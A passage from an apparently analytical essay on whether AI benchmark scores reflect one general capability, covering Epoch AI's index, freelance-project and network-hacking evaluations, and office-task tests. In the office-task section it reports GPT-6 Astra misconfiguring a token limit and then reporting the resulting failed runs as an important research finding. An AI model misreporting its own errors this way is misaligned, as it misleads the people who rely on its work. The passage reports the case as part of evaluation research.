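As before, θ is the agent's ability and a is the slope, but b now measures how easy the task is. The last term adds other abilities u, and the weights v measure how much each task depends on them. To set the starting values, the researchers assumed that some tasks had no chance of success and that the success rates of the rest followed a beta distribution.

They then tried to predict a new agent's full score from its results on 10% of the tasks. The average error ranged from 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points across the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a simpler method that models only one ability did about as well, with an error of 1.86 points compared with 1.92 for the full method. On SWE-bench Pro, the simpler method's error was 7.7 points, compared with 2.1. Pro may require several abilities, or the simpler method may have had too little data, because only 10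 or 11 agents were available to estimate the properties of each Pro task.

Predicting a total is also easier than predicting which tasks an agent will solve, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out. Chen and colleagues found that a new agent could get different results on two tasks even when every earlier agent had the same results on both. Their model allowed for this uncertainty, and its predictions were worse without that allowance.

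### A general factor across benchmarks

Other analyses compare scores on whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits each benchmark with a logistic curve that gives the expected score at each level of the index, much as an item response curve does for a single task.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how well a single number per model summarizes benchmark scores. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

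The second component, which was only borderline significant, favoured models that were good at computer use and other multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude. Newer models also differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind in software engineering.

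Benchmarks in different subjects also rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

This general factor does not prove that agents have a general skill within one family of tasks. The analysis uses each benchmark's average score, which is the same for the nested and scattered agents in the grid above. A model could raise its average by learning a separate trick for each task.

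Progress over time can also create a correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose two such skills each improve by ten points with every generation of models. Within a generation, scores on each skill vary independently, with a standard deviation of five points. Over five generations, the correlation between the skills would be 0.89, even though a model's score on one skill would not help predict how it compares with others of its generation on the other. Epoch AI similarly notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

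The methods may add to the effect. Most models have no score on many benchmarks, so the Claudiness analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which tends to make the data look more orderly. Different benchmarks may also reward the same irrelevant habit, such as giving answers in the expected format. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and warns that leaderboard scores contain substantial noise, which makes it unclear when rankings reflect real differences in capability.

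### Freelance projects and a simulated network

If agents fail a task because their general ability is below some threshold, the failure should disappear as models improve, and success should spread to related tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent succeeds on a project if judges rate its work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

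If both tests used all 240 projects, successes rose from six to about 99, an increase too large for luck to explain. That means an agent completed at least 93 projects that the best agent in 2025 had failed 13 months earlier.

Six early successes across 23 fields are too few to show which kinds of work agents mastered first. If the fields were equal in size, each would have about ten projects, so the later total of 99 successes would have to come from at least ten fields. Half the fields could still have had none. Comparing each field's results across successive models would show whether progress was gradual everywhere or came one field at a time.

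Some early failures may have come from incomplete or malformed files. According to a reader's comment under *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), 35.7% of the failures on the index were incomplete or malformed, and 45.6% were below professional standard. An agent that learned to deliver complete files in the right format could pass some projects without getting better at the work.

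Failure turned into success even more abruptly on a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never breached it. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had breached it in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than intended. We can't be sure that the models alone made the difference without knowing whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

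GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index (166 against 162), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. A small general improvement can still take a model from always failing a task to always succeeding if the task has many steps that must all work, as in the Tower of Hanoi. OpenAI may also have improved the model's security skills specifically, and the network results are consistent with either explanation.

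### Work that no model did well enough

Models that can breach a hardened network still failed at ordinary office work when Epoch AI tested them on its own tasks. In the October round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive, and got one attempt per task with no human help.

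The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two were roughly tied on the general index, where *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at a record 174. The index therefore did not predict the 17-point difference on these tasks, although some of that difference could be luck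 because there were so few tasks.

These zeros depend heavily on how Epoch AI defined success. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor but not of an employee. As with the robot tasks, meeting every criterion is also much harder than meeting most of them.

The number of attempts was also small. A model that tries 11 tasks once each and fails them all could still have an average success probability of up to 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for measuring the work that remains, but scores can then stay at zero even as models take over more of the work.

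### Targeted training that looks like general growth

The models did better on Epoch AI's clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement. The judgement tasks may be harder. But developers can also train models more easily on tasks that a program can grade, since reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of tasks they have been trained on most, even if other tasks are no harder.

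Epoch AI's Claudiness analysis describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, because every new model would improve on most benchmarks.

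The analysis treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and had not made a similar effort in mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive, because they might buy them even if training in one area helped greatly in others.

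Results on two video games provide some evidence of transfer. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so their training data probably included a lot about it. Epoch AI also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, though the sequel's highest difficulty is easier. Knowledge of the original game alone cannot explain the wins in the sequel. But the games are similar, so training on other strategy games like them could have helped with both.

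Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a new and unusual benchmark still follow the general index. But only a model's developer knows what was in its training data, so it is hard for others to tell which benchmarks are unusual for that model. Benchmarks also get the most attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample of new tasks.

Researchers who control the training could run a more decisive test within one family of tasks. The flaws in CWE-bench, for instance, fall into ten classes. A developer could train a model to repair flaws from five classes and compare its success on the other five before and after training. A general skill at finding and repairing flaws should improve results on all ten classes, while separate tricks would help mainly with the five used in training. Repeating the experiment with different sets of five would show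 whether the result depended on similarities between particular classes.
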